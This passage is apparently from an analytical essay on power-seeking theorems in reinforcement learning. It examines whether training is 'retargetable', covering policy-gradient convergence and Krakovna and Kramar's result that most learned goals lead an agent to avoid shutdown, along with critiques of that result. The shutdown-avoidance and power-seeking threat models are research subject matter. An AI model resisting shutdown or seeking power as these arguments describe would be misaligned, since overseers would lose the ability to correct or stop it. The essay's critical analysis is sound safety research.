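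Their demonstration uses three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and an agent that starts with 94 per cent of its probability on the worst action. If the best action starts with 5 per cent and the second-best with 1 per cent, the policy is already close to optimal after 100 updates. If those two probabilities are swapped, the agent first moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. Swapping the starting probabilities of two actions has the same effect as swapping their rewards and keeping the starting probabilities fixed, so the demonstration is also a retargeting experiment, in which one target takes at least seventy times as long to reach as the other.

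Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace the delay to the *worst* actions. In the middle row of the table, action 3 pays nothing and holds the average down to 0.86. Action 1 pays 0.9, so it counts as better than average and gets reinforced. As training makes action 3 rarer, the average rises and this undeserved credit disappears. When the policy is concentrated on the second-best of three actions, the best one gains faster only if its probability exceeds that of the worst by a factor of at least

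(second-best reward − worst reward) / (2 × (best reward − second-best reward)).

For rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the factor is 4.5, and the agent starts at 1. If the rewards were 1, 0.99 and 0, the factor would be 49.5. A short training run is therefore most likely to fail for permutations that replace the best outcome with one whose reward is nearly as high.

To fix this, Mei and Osband weight each action's contribution to the update by a factor that depends on how good and how surprising the action is. In the limiting version, actions with below-average reward contribute nothing. Applied to the middle row of the table, this changes the first step from +0.036 to −0.0027 for action 1 and from +0.007 to +0.0049 for action 2, so action 2, the better of the two, gains on action 1 from the start. They prove that the time to escape from near a wrong action grows only with the logarithm of the head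 start, whereas the standard update can take exponentially long. Two training algorithms with the same reward function, policy class and number of updates can therefore differ in whether they are retargetable.

With many states, a uniform start no longer guarantees a reasonable training time. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed an environment with at most three actions in each state. The agent begins with equal probabilities for all actions, training starts episodes in every state equally often, and the gradients are exact. Even so, the number of updates needed to come within 0.07 of the optimal average value is at least

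(c₁/η) × S^(2^(c₂/(1−γ))),

where S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. The environment is a chain in which the agent cannot learn the right action in one state until it has learned it in earlier ones. Each main state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places before it. If the first takes a thousand updates, the third takes some 30,000, the fifth over 5 million and the seventh over 13 billion.

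This delay comes from the layout of the environment, not from biased starting preferences or unlucky sampling. It can therefore arise when a permutation moves the reward from a near state to a far one. But Li and colleagues deliberately built a worst case for one reward function, and their theorem does not show how many permutations of an ordinary reward would make learning as slow.

With one exception, the flip does come in all these cases if training lasts long enough. Mei and colleagues' convergence proof for problems with many states assumes that training starts in every state with some positive probability. In their counterexample, training never starts in one isolated state, and the policy there never improves, for the same reason that rewards in unvisited states could not retarget DQN.

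### When sampling makes a mistake permanent

Computing an exact gradient requires the average reward of every action, which a real agent does not know. It takes an action, sees one reward, and updates on that. Sampling can turn a slow start into a permanent failure, depending on how strongly the agent updates on each sample.

The natural policy gradient corrects for the factor π(a), so the preferences for unlikely actions no longer change slowly. With exact rewards, each preference rises in proportion to its action's reward. In the middle row of the table, with η = 0.4, action 2 would overtake action 1 after 73 updates instead of roughly a thousand. With sampling, the agent must estimate the rewards of actions it did not take. The usual estimate divides the observed reward by the probability of the action taken and assigns zero to the other actions. This estimate is correct on average, but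 if all rewards are positive, any action the agent takes becomes more likely, even a bad one.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, proved that under this update the agent has a positive probability of settling permanently on any action, however poor. That probability can be large. Suppose two actions give rewards of 0.9 and 1, the agent starts with a probability of 0.9 on the first, and η is 1. If the agent keeps taking the first action, that action's probability rises to 0.961 after one update, 0.984 after two and 0.994 after three. The probability that the agent never tries the better action is the product of 0.9 and all the later probabilities, about 0.84. If the first action makes up A and the second makes up B, swapping their rewards fails to redirect training, even after a billion updates.

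Whether an agent can get stuck in this way depends on what Mei, Dai and colleagues call the committal rate, which is how fast the probability of taking any other action shrinks when the agent happens to take the same action every time. If that probability shrinks like 1/t, the chances of trying something else are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum is infinite, so the agent is certain to try another action eventually. If it shrinks like 1/t² or exponentially, the sum is finite and the agent may never switch. A method can be certain of reaching the best action only if, when the agent repeats any inferior action, the probability of taking another shrinks no faster than 1/t. The plain softmax gradient shrinks it at exactly that rate, because the factor 1 − π(a) in its sampled update approaches zero as the probability of the repeated action approaches one. The natural gradient shrinks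 it much faster.

Staying within the limit restricts how fast a method can converge. They prove that, under some conditions, a method with no outside information to tell the best action from the others faces a trade-off. Either it is certain to converge to the best action but does so no faster than 1/t, or it has some chance of converging faster and some chance of never reaching the best action.

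Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, had observed such failures in a problem with two arms that give rewards of 1 and 0. Policy gradient methods usually subtract a baseline from each reward before updating. This changes the update from a single sample but not the average update. Chung and colleagues set the baseline to −1, so that even the reward of 0 counted as 1 in the update. They ran the natural gradient 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. At the smallest step size, 5 per cent of the runs ended on the wrong arm, compared with 14 per cent at the middle one and 22 per cent at the largest.

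These failures do not always prevent retargetability. Suppose that both arms start out equally likely. Swapping the rewards then swaps the results, so if 78 per cent of runs end on arm 1 when arm 1 has the higher reward, 78 per cent end on arm 2 when arm 2 does. The definition requires only that the more probable outcome change, and it does, even though 22 per cent of the runs were permanently stuck on the wrong arm. Permanent commitment prevents retargeting only when it also favours one arm regardless of the rewards, as it did for the agent that started at 0.9.

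Chung and colleagues found the same tendency in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, the best in the furthest room. They calculated the value of each action exactly and averaged over 50 runs. With low baselines, the agent often settled early on a poor policy, and with the lowest, it got stuck on one that reached no goal. The layout favours some goals over others, so the failures would not cancel out across permutations, whereas they do for two equal arms.

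Several changes to the algorithm remove the permanent failures, at least in bandit problems. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient converges with any bounded baseline if the agent keeps trying every action often enough and corrects its updates for the extra exploration. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that, when rewards have no noise, using the policy's current average reward as the baseline also ensures convergence. A third option is to train several times and keep the best agent. If single runs fail 22 per cent of the time, five independent runs all fail about once in two thousand attempts. The selection then counts as part of the training process, so a laboratory that restarts failed runs has a more retargetable process than the algorithm alone.

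It is less clear how far the commitment results apply to commonly used algorithms. Mei, Dai and colleagues point out that TRPO and PPO are based on the natural gradient, and they say their theory explains why practitioners need to try several random seeds. That explanation is plausible, but the proofs cover only the plain natural gradient update with noiseless rewards. PPO also limits how far the policy can move in one step, and the proofs do not establish the effect of that limit.

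Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, later proved that the plain softmax gradient, with sampled rewards and a constant learning rate, converges to the best arm at a rate of 1/t, because it never stops trying every arm. Their proof needed a learning rate small enough for the given problem. *Small steps no more* (2025) removed that restriction and showed that any constant learning rate leads to the best arm with probability 1, provided that no two arms have the same average reward. So in this setting, unlimited training with this algorithm removes any starting bias.

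Two results from 2026 show how little eventual convergence guarantees about a run of realistic length. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, bounds the regret, which is the total reward lost by not always taking the best arm. His bound requires a learning rate of the order of the squared gap between the best two arms, divided by the largest gap and by the logarithm of the number of rounds. Halving the gap between the best two arms divides the permitted learning rate by four and multiplies the regret bound by four. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) likewise shows, for a continuous-time version, that the policy converges to the best arm at every fixed learning rate, but it bounds the regret only for small ones. Chung and colleagues had already observed this in experiments. Their plain softmax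 agents were certain to find the better arm eventually, but some still had policies close to always choosing the wrong one when the experiment stopped.

### Symmetry in a network's starting weights

The convergence proofs above cover policies that have a separate preference for each action in each state. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so an update in one state changes behaviour in others, and the proofs no longer apply. The symmetry argument from the five-armed bandit, which does not depend on training succeeding, still applies.

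In a fully connected network, each first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of all the inputs. If we permute the inputs and the first-layer weights in the same way, every sum stays the same, and so does the network's output. The gradients are also the same apart from that permutation, so each update preserves the match, and the network remains a permuted copy of the original throughout training. If the starting weights of the first layer are independent draws from a single distribution, as they normally are, the permuted start is exactly as likely as the original one. Training on permuted inputs therefore yields the same distribution of networks as training on the original inputs, with the permutation applied to the first-layer weights. This property, called equivariance, holds for any depth, learning rate or length of training.

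However, the theorem permutes rewards among outcomes, not inputs to a network. The two coincide if the network has one input for each state, which is 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise (a "one-hot" input). Permuting the inputs then relabels the states. Because a reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own data, the environment must also work the same way after the relabelling.

Suppose a hall has five doors, each leading to a room where the episode ends. Swapping rooms 1 and 4 along with their doors leaves the hall working exactly as before. If the network's initial outputs for the five doors are also alike, the probability of ending in room 4 after the rewards of rooms 1 and 4 are swapped equals the probability of ending in room 1 before the rewards are swapped. Let A be room 1 and B the other four rooms. The argument for the bandit then applies, so training the network is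 4-retargetable from A to B.

In a second version of the house, the hall has two doors, one to room 1 and one to a second hall, from which the agent can reach rooms 2 to 5. Swapping rooms 1 and 4 now changes the map, because room 4 moves from two steps away to one. Relabelling the inputs cannot undo that change, so equivariance no longer relates the two training runs. Unfortunately, the second house is the one that resembles the power-seeking argument. There, B is the larger set because the second door keeps four rooms within reach. Equivariance covers swaps among those four rooms, but these never take the agent from A to B. For the swaps that do, one has to show that training works well enough to find the reward in either place.

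Agents that take images as input are further from the ideal. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so it responds to patterns of neighbouring pixels. Shuffling the pixels destroys those patterns, and no equally likely starting network would respond to the shuffled images as the original network responds to the ordinary ones. A fully connected network would restore the symmetry between pixels, but this would not help much, because exchanging the rewards of two screens in Montezuma's Revenge does not correspond to any rearrangement of pixels.

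Pretrained weights break the symmetry in a different way. Earlier training has emphasised some inputs and behaviours far more than others. A permuted copy of the weights would be an equally valid set of parameters, but the starting weights are not drawn at random, so the argument that both starts are equally likely fails. Reinforcement learning on language models starts from pretrained weights.

Finally, a network tends to give similar outputs for similar states, which makes some reward functions easier to learn than their permutations. If neighbouring states have similar rewards, what the network learns in one helps in the next. If a permutation scatters those rewards at random, updates for different states partly undo one another. In an extreme case, a robot passes two levers that look identical to its camera, so it pulls each with the same probability. If every pull earns a reward of 1,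 the robot can easily learn to pull both. If the rewards for pulling the second lever and leaving it alone are then swapped, the robot should pull only the first, but no single probability makes it do so reliably. When a flip from A to B depends on that behaviour, more training will never produce it, because the network cannot represent the policy.

Training may fail to reach the right policy even when the network can represent it. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) studies policies that compute each action's preference from shared features and learn from actions that another policy chose. Even with a single situation and fixed rewards, the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions. At a local maximum, every small change to the weights lowers the estimated reward, so gradient steps stop there.

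Mei and Osband report a similar limit for their faster update. When several states share the same weights but require opposite changes to them, training can converge to a suboptimal policy. But when they tested the update on a network rewarded for classifying handwritten digits, it recovered from bad starts faster than the standard update did. They conclude that the counterexample limits the theory but need not rule out the method in practice. That seems fair, though recovery on one problem doesn't show how often a permuted reward would lead to a suboptimal policy.

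### The average over starts and the single run

Equivariance holds for the average over starting weights, which the definition of retargetability also uses. A single starting network may have a strong bias even if the average has none. In the earlier example with three actions, suppose each action is equally likely to be the one that starts with probability 0.9, while the other two start at 0.05. The agent trains for a hundred updates with η = 0.4 on rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. If the best action starts at 0.9, it remains the most likely. If the worst does, the agent soon switches to mostly taking the best action. If the second-best does, the agent still mostly takes it after the hundred updates. Averaged over the three starts, the best action ends with a probability of roughly 0.6.

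The same is true whichever action gets the reward of 1. Action 1 is therefore more probable than the other two together in only two of the six arrangements, and each swap reverses the result in both. When the starting probability of action 1 was fixed at 0.9, the count after the same hundred updates was four to two in favour of A. The learning rule, the rewards and the length of training are the same in both cases, so drawing the starting preferences at random is enough to make the process retargetable.

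A claim should therefore specify which process it concerns. In Turner and Tadepalli's semi-formal argument about Montezuma's Revenge, the algorithm updates a network from a fixed starting point. Averaging over starting points can't cancel the bias here, so the process is retargetable only if training overcomes it.

An average across runs can also hide the fact that no network responds to the reward. Suppose that every network keeps choosing whichever action was most likely under its starting weights, regardless of the reward. If the distribution of starting weights is symmetric, this process is equivariant and meets the condition trivially, like the agent that picks at random. Experimenters can detect this by training from the same starting weights before and after permuting the rewards. If each run ends with the same action both times, the reward had no influence, however evenly the actions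 are spread across runs.

When every run starts from the same pretrained network, the runs differ only because of randomness in sampling and exploration. Averaging over that randomness smooths out lucky and unlucky runs, but it cannot remove a bias already in the pretrained network, because every run starts with the same preferences.

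## Arguments that replace the reward with a learned goal

The results so far treat training as a map from rewards to behaviour, without assuming anything about the agent's goals. But the situations that matter most for power-seeking, such as an operator reaching for the off switch of a very capable system, may never come up in training. If they don't, the rewards attached to them have no effect, as with DQN. To predict what an agent will do in those situations, several researchers suppose that training has given it a goal and ask what an agent with that goal would choose. This makes the theorem much easier to apply, but the goal replaces the reward as the parameter, so the theorem no longer describes how behaviour depends on the reward.

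### What reward does to a network

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against assuming that a trained agent pursues its reward. It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The argument covers model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, in which reward affects the network only through the updates it causes. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which are mostly about recognising and gripping rubbish. The robot may later learn that the button causes the reward, but training has never strengthened any tendency to press it.

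Turner considers the objection that training should produce agents that want reward, because it selects agents that collect a lot of it. He answers that the same selection favours anything that accompanied the reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the building, then training selects just as strongly for approaching red things. Selection therefore does not single out reward-seeking, though reward-seeking could still be likely. To argue that it is unlikely, Turner relies on an informal account of which computations get strengthened, and he says he is not certain of that account. He does not analyse reinforcement learning on pretrained language models.

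The essay also dismisses convergence theorems, on the grounds that they require an agent to try everything and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. This objection is fair for a robot near a staircase but too broad for bandits, where trying every arm does no harm. Even if training converged to the best policy, that would not show which goal the agent has, because the same policy can be best for many goals.

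The essay's second claim is that rewards differ from utilities. Utilities express how good outcomes are relative to one another, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. Rewards are inputs to an update rule, and such a shift can change what an agent learns, as it did for the bandit learner whose payoffs all became negative. Permuting the rewards therefore need not permute what the agent values in the same way.

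Turner has since applied the argument to his own papers. He thinks the 2021 paper on optimal policies is badly affected by the mistake of treating reward as the agent's target, and the 2022 paper less so because it deals with learned policies. He also thinks the 2022 paper has some chance of applying to realistic training. He later said he regretted the time he had spent on the power-seeking work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he described the whole field of AI alignment as "partially founded on fundamentally confused ideas".

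### From reward to goal to behaviour

Turner's argument does not formally rule out retargetability, because the definition requires only that behaviour change with the reward, whatever the agent's goal. In situations outside training, however, the reward must influence behaviour by shaping the agent's goal, and that goal must then determine what the agent does. Turner and Tadepalli assume that the reward shapes the goal, in a passage they label as speculation. They suggest that a highly capable agent may be optimising goals it represents internally, and that different reward settings would train different goals into it, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities. If so, they conclude, advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward function.

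The assumption that different rewards instil different goals does not imply this conclusion. Six permutations of a reward could instil six different goals that all lead the robot to let people switch it off, so the permutations would not retarget the robot away from shutdown. The theorem requires that whenever a reward produces a goal favouring A, each of n fixed permutations of that reward produces a goal favouring B. If shutdown never occurs in training, those permutations can change the goal only by changing the rewards for other things. Moving the reward from tidying to fetching coffee, for example, would have to turn a robot that accepts shutdown in a new building into one that resists it. That may happen in some cases.

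It is also possible that nearly every reward people use instils a goal that the agent can achieve only while it is running. In that case hardly any reward favours shutdown, and training meets the condition trivially. This would be bad for safety, but the prediction would rest on the claim about goals, not on the theorem.

Thorstad objects that the speculation goes well beyond what Turner and Tadepalli proved and needs a detailed argument of its own. He is right, and they do not claim otherwise. In discussing the 2021 theorem, he also asks how a statement about most permutations could bear on behaviour. It can't describe a single agent's reasoning, because an agent unsure of its reward maximises expected reward without considering permutations. It could instead mean that the designers or the environment might easily have been different, and that the agent would then have learned something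 like the permuted reward. Thorstad thinks this reading underrates designers. But only the second claim, about what the agent would have learned, matters to whether training is retargetable, and one can investigate it without knowing which rewards designers are likely to choose.

### Nine rooms and an off switch

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) instead hold the training reward fixed and ask which goals the agent might have learned. They represent a goal as a reward function that the agent has in effect adopted, which may differ from the training reward. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the agent's action in each state it visited during training is the best available. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, if the coin is always at the end of the level during training, the set includes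 both reaching the coin and reaching the end.

They then put the agent in a state it never visited in training. One action there leads with certainty to shutdown, a terminal state that is also new, and the other actions lead elsewhere. Some of the states the agent can reach are *recurrent*, which means some policy returns to them again and again with probability 1.

Suppose a robot enters an unfamiliar hall, where it can shut itself down or go into any of nine rooms and stay there. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, so that each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Staying in a room from the first step onwards is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 times the room's reward. The robot receives the shutdown reward only once. If its goal assigns a reward of 8 to shutdown, 0.5 to one room and 0 to the others, then shutdown is worth 8 and the best room 5, so the robot shuts down. If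 the rewards for shutdown and that room are swapped, shutdown is worth 0.5 and the room 80, so the robot stays on.

The same swap works for any recurrent state whose expected discounted number of visits, V, is greater than 1. If shutdown is best, its reward must be at least V times that of the recurrent state. If both rewards are zero, the swap changes nothing. Otherwise, shutdown has the larger reward, and the swap moves it to the recurrent state, where the agent can collect it repeatedly. Swaps with different recurrent states put the larger reward in different places, so they never produce the same goal.

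Under Krakovna and Kramar's Theorem 2, the agent's choice is n-retargetable from shutdown to the other actions, where n is the number of reachable recurrent states with V above 1. At least n/(n+1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90 per cent with nine rooms.

The discount factor determines which rooms qualify. If the robot first reaches a room on step k and then stays, V is γ^(k−1)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.5, only rooms one step away qualify. The limit rises to 22 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 steps at γ = 0.99.

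The theorem rests on the following assumptions, most of which Krakovna and Kramar list themselves as matters for future work:

- the agent learns a goal in training, and acts optimally for that goal in the new situation;
- training picks the goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set;
- the environment has finitely many states and actions;
- all rewards are nonnegative, and the discount factor is high;
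- the agent cannot reach any training state from the new state.

The final assumption is stronger than the proof requires. Each swap involves only states the robot did not visit in training, so the argument still works if the robot can also return to visited states, provided n counts only the unvisited recurrent states.

The theorem does, however, depend heavily on the assumption that rewards are nonnegative. Suppose the ten rewards in the hall are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The chance that shutdown is best is then one in ten billion, far below the 10 per cent that the theorem allows, because the agent receives a room's reward ten times and the shutdown reward only once. If the rewards lie between −1 and 0 instead, the agent receives a room's negative reward ten times, and shutdown is best for 65 per cent of goals. If the agent also receives the shutdown reward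 on every later step, as it does in the rooms, the sign of the rewards no longer matters, and shutdown is best for exactly one goal in ten, as counting alone would give.

The proof also needs the swapped goals to remain in the training-compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar say that they do, because rewards on unvisited states do not alter the rewards received in training. But suppose the new hall lies behind a door that the robot passed every day in training and never opened. A swap that puts a reward of 8 on a room in that hall could make opening the door the best action. The robot's training behaviour would then no longer be optimal for the swapped goal, and the goal would drop out of the set. Ruling this out requires either comparing the robot's behaviour only with alternatives that stay within the training states, or assuming that no action in training leads to the new ones. The second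 assumption is natural when the test is a separate level of a game, but less so for an agent in one continuous world.

### What the swaps permute

Both theorems use the same definition of retargetability, but they apply it to different procedures:

| | Turner and Tadepalli on training | Krakovna and Kramar |
|---|---|---|
| What the permutation changes | the reward given to training | the goal that the agent may have learned |
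| Range of parameters, Θ | reward functions under consideration | goals that fit one agent's training behaviour |
| Procedure that responds | training, followed by the agent's behaviour | optimal choice for a given goal |
| What "most" counts | rewards that one could train on | goals that one training run could have produced |

Krakovna and Kramar's swaps exchange the rewards of two states that training never visited. As with DQN, making such a swap in the training reward would not change the agent's behaviour, including its choice in the hall. The swaps therefore cannot retarget the training process, but Krakovna and Kramar do not need them to, because their theorem shows retargetability for a planner that receives a goal and acts optimally on it.

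The 2021 theorem already covered optimal planners, and Krakovna and Kramar add the choice of Θ. They show that fitting the training data does not determine the agent's values for new states, so a planner given one of the goals that fit can still be retargeted. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, writes that their result "moves the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility rather than discharging it". This gives them slightly too much credit, because the agent must still act optimally for whatever goal it has learned.

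Because the parameter is different, the experiment must be too. Researchers can test Turner and Tadepalli's condition by permuting the reward and training again. Testing Krakovna and Kramar's theorem would require training many agents on the *same* reward and finding out how their goals for unfamiliar states are distributed. Whether permuting the reward redirects training would neither confirm nor refute their theorem.

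### From every orbit to most goals

The theorem establishes a ratio within each orbit, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion is about the majority of the goal set. For a finite set of goals, a ratio that holds in every orbit also holds overall, because orbits don't overlap and together make up the whole set. For example, if goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown outnumber the others by nine to one in every orbit, they do so in the whole set.

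There are infinitely many goals with real-valued rewards, so we compare volumes instead of counting. Swapping two coordinates preserves volume, so the nine swaps turn the region of goals that favour shutdown into nine non-overlapping regions of the same volume that favour staying on. This gives the majority that Krakovna and Kramar claim if goals are drawn uniformly. Because there is no uniform distribution over all nonnegative numbers, the rewards must first be limited to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, that is the same for every unvisited state.

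The count therefore does license the conclusion if the draw is uniform. If it is not, the same argument gives a weaker bound. Suppose that training makes a goal that favours shutdown at most k times as likely as any of the goals its swaps produce. Each swapped region then has at least 1/k of the original region's probability, and

probability of avoiding shutdown ≥ (n/k) × probability of choosing it.

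With n = 9 and k = 3, the odds are at least three to one. Once k reaches 9, the bound no longer guarantees a majority.

We have good reason to expect k to be large. A uniform draw gives every unvisited state a value unrelated to what the agent learned elsewhere, so it describes a learner that does not generalise at all. But in CoinRun, agents trained with the coin at the end of the level tend to run to the end even when the coin is somewhere else. Under a uniform draw, the end of a new level would be no more attractive to them than any other square.

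The uniform draw of goals gives stranger results if training includes shutdown. Suppose a robot has obeyed a thousand red shutdown buttons and now faces one in a slightly different shade. If the shade is part of the state, the new state and everything reachable from it are unvisited, so the theorem still implies that the robot will probably refuse to shut down. A network that treats similar inputs similarly would probably comply. Thorstad's complaint that power-seeking theorems ignore what designers do applies only partly to Krakovna and Kramar, since their goal set excludes every goal that conflicts with the training behaviour. But under the uniform draw, designers influence the goal only in states the agent visited during training.

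A defender can reply that the theorem need not predict *which* goal an agent learns, as long as most candidate goals lead it to avoid shutdown. This is plausible in CoinRun, because an agent that pursues the coin and one that pursues the end of the level would both fail if they shut down first. However, that conclusion comes from examining the two likely goals and does not depend on the theorem. The 90 per cent figure assumes a uniform draw, so evidence against that assumption also counts against the figure.

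### How many states is shutdown?

The value of n depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad gives the example of "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. He directs it at the 2021 theorem, but it applies equally well to the hall with nine rooms. Suppose the shutdown state is replaced with 90 Dreamland states, in each of which the robot counts a different sheep, and the robot can enter any of them and stay there. If all 99 values come from the same distribution, the best state is in Dreamland 91 per cent of the time. The reasoning that led us to predict that the robot would resist shutdown would now lead us to predict that it will enter Dreamland and stay there.

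Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep are much alike and value them similarly, then the number of states does not predict what it will do. If it would instead head for Dreamland, designers could easily make it harmless.

The best reply accepts the first option but counts two states separately only if the agent's goal can give them different values. Turner and Tadepalli's four item weights in Montezuma's Revenge already work this way, since the game has a vast number of screens but the reward distinguishes them only by the items they show. If a network represents all the sheep identically, Dreamland has one value and counts as one outcome. But nine rooms that look alike to the robot would also count as one, and the guaranteed 90 per cent would fall to 50. The reply saves the counting argument, but n now depends on which distinctions the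 network has learned to make, and therefore on training, so it can no longer be read off a map of the environment.

### Random goals without rewards

Thorstad also objects that agents capable of threatening humanity would be too sophisticated for a framework that attaches rewards to states. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly answers this objection. Tarsney drops discounted rewards and considers an agent that maximises the expected value of any utility function over final outcomes. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws the utility function at random from a distribution that treats all permutations of the values as equally likely, rules out no region of possible functions, and almost never makes all outcomes equally good.

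He measures power by the probability distributions over outcomes ("lotteries") that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some further ones, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. If the larger position contains a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries rather than the lotteries themselves, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it, but not always more likely.

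Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all positions in a way that predicts a random agent's choices. His counterexample works with any number of outcomes from three up. With ten, the agent can either eliminate one outcome and face equal chances of the other nine, or raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leave the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 will eliminate the bad one, for an expected utility of 1 compared with 0.92. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 will raise the good one's probability, for 0.25 compared with 0.11. Each kind of utility function has ten permutations, all of which lead to the same choice of power, so if Θ includes both kinds, even this ideal planner is not retargetable in either direction.

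He concludes that the positive results are most useful for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. They are less useful for agents in a world of many competing powers, where every option closes off others.

For trained agents, the assumption that all permutations are equally likely raises the same problem as Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw. Tarsney says he has given no argument that real agents' goals are anything like random. He uses the result to support a more modest claim, that if most goals make power attractive, it may be hard to be confident before deployment that training has removed the attraction. That depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, which he leaves open.

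One of Tarsney's results holds however training selects goals. When a position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, *every* agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes prefers it. Tarsney suggests that survival usually comes close to this, since an agent that stays on could still do nothing and get roughly what shutdown would have given it. But an agent trained to accept shutdown may care about having complied, and it cannot get that by refusing and then sitting idle.

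## Experiments that change the reward and train again

Assumptions about an agent's goal cannot show how training responds to a different reward. To find out, someone has to change the reward and train again. Three kinds of experiment look as though they do this, but they measure different things:

| Experiment | What changes between runs | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| fresh training on each of many rewards | the reward | whether the result follows the reward, and the flip rate if the rewards are permutations of one another |
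| repeated training on one reward with new random seeds | starting weights, exploration and sampling | P(A \| θ) for that one reward |
| further training of an existing agent on a new reward | the reward and the starting network | how an agent's history affects what it learns next |

A random seed is a number that fixes all the chance events in a run, so agents with different seeds start from different weights and explore differently.

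Testing the definition directly requires permuting the reward function and training a new agent on each permuted version. No published study appears to have done this with neural networks and a fixed set of permutations, then counted where the agents ended up, but two projects come fairly close.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a collection of small diagnostic tasks known as BSuite, includes a bandit task whose arms pay fixed amounts between 0 and 1. Each agent plays 10,000 episodes under each of 20 seeds. The suite's outline of the task does not specify whether the seed also decides which arm pays what. If it does, the 20 runs use reward functions drawn from a single orbit. Even then, we would learn little from the runs, because each score summarises the reward lost over a whole run and does not show which arm the agent settled on. And if the arms start out interchangeable,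 the symmetry argument already proves that training is retargetable, without any experiment.

The other is POWERplay, software that Edouard Harris released in 2022. Clark cites it as a measurement of power-seeking incentives in gridworlds, which are small mazes made of squares. It ranks positions by power, which it estimates as how well an agent could do from each position, averaged over many reward functions. Because these estimates assume that the agent already plays well, POWERplay cannot detect a reward that fails to redirect training.

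### One algorithm on 150 tasks

Indirect evidence is easier to find, because researchers often train one algorithm on many tasks. DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and practises on sequences of events that the model predicts. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, tested it on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft. They kept the learning rate and almost every other setting fixed, and it matched or beat most of the specialised algorithms they compared it with. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), lists the settings that varied. The networks for the simulated robots had 12 million weights instead of 200 million, and the amount of training per step of experience differed by up to a factor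 of 32 between groups.

Most of these tasks differ in much more than their rewards. Going from Pong to Minecraft changes the whole environment, which the theorem holds fixed. The simulated robots are a better comparison, because the same two-legged walker has separate tasks that reward standing, walking and running. In the earlier version, agents that saw only camera images scored 976, 961 and 684 on these tasks, out of 1,000. An agent that stood still could not score 684 for running, so changing the reward did change the behaviour. But the three rewards are not permutations of one another, and all three require the walker to stay upright.

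In the same tables, Dreamer failed badly at some games. It scored 0 in Pitfall and averaged −29,965 in Skiing, far worse than random play at −17,098. In Freeway it scored 34 when trained for 200 million steps, above the human reference score of 30, but 0 when trained for only 400,000. If a permutation moved the reward to something as hard to learn as Freeway, an experimenter might record a failed flip after the shorter run and a successful one after the longer run.

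Deep Sea, a task in BSuite, isolates the difficulty of exploration. The agent crosses a grid and must choose the right direction at every step to reach the one large reward, even though each correct step carries a small penalty. Dreamer, PPO and DQN all scored 0.00, while Bootstrapped DQN, a variant that explores by keeping several estimates of each action's value, scored 1.00. Yet Dreamer averaged higher across all of BSuite's tasks, 66 per cent to 60. If a permutation moved the large reward from a nearby square to the far corner of Deep Sea, it would probably redirect Bootstrapped DQN but not Dreamer. Turner and Tadepalli's conjecture that more impressive algorithms are more retargetable therefore can't hold as a general rule if impressiveness is measured by benchmark averages.

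An agent's success on tasks that people designed is poor evidence of how it would do under arbitrary permutations of the reward, because designers put rewards where a learner has some chance of finding them. In Minecraft, Dreamer received 1 point for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, starting with a log, a plank, a stick and a crafting table. The game has over 400 items. If it had exactly 400 and we permuted the item rewards at random, about 88 per cent of the permutations would give no reward for any of those first four. Some would reward other common items, such as dirt, so the agent might still learn to collect something. But many of the rewards would fall on items that require a long chain of crafting, with no points for the earlier steps.

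All ten Dreamer agents trained on the designers' own reward found a diamond at some point in training, but by the end they obtained one in only 0.4 per cent of episodes. Let A be the episodes without a diamond and B those with one. The definition concerns what the trained agent brings about, so this reward still favours A by a wide margin.

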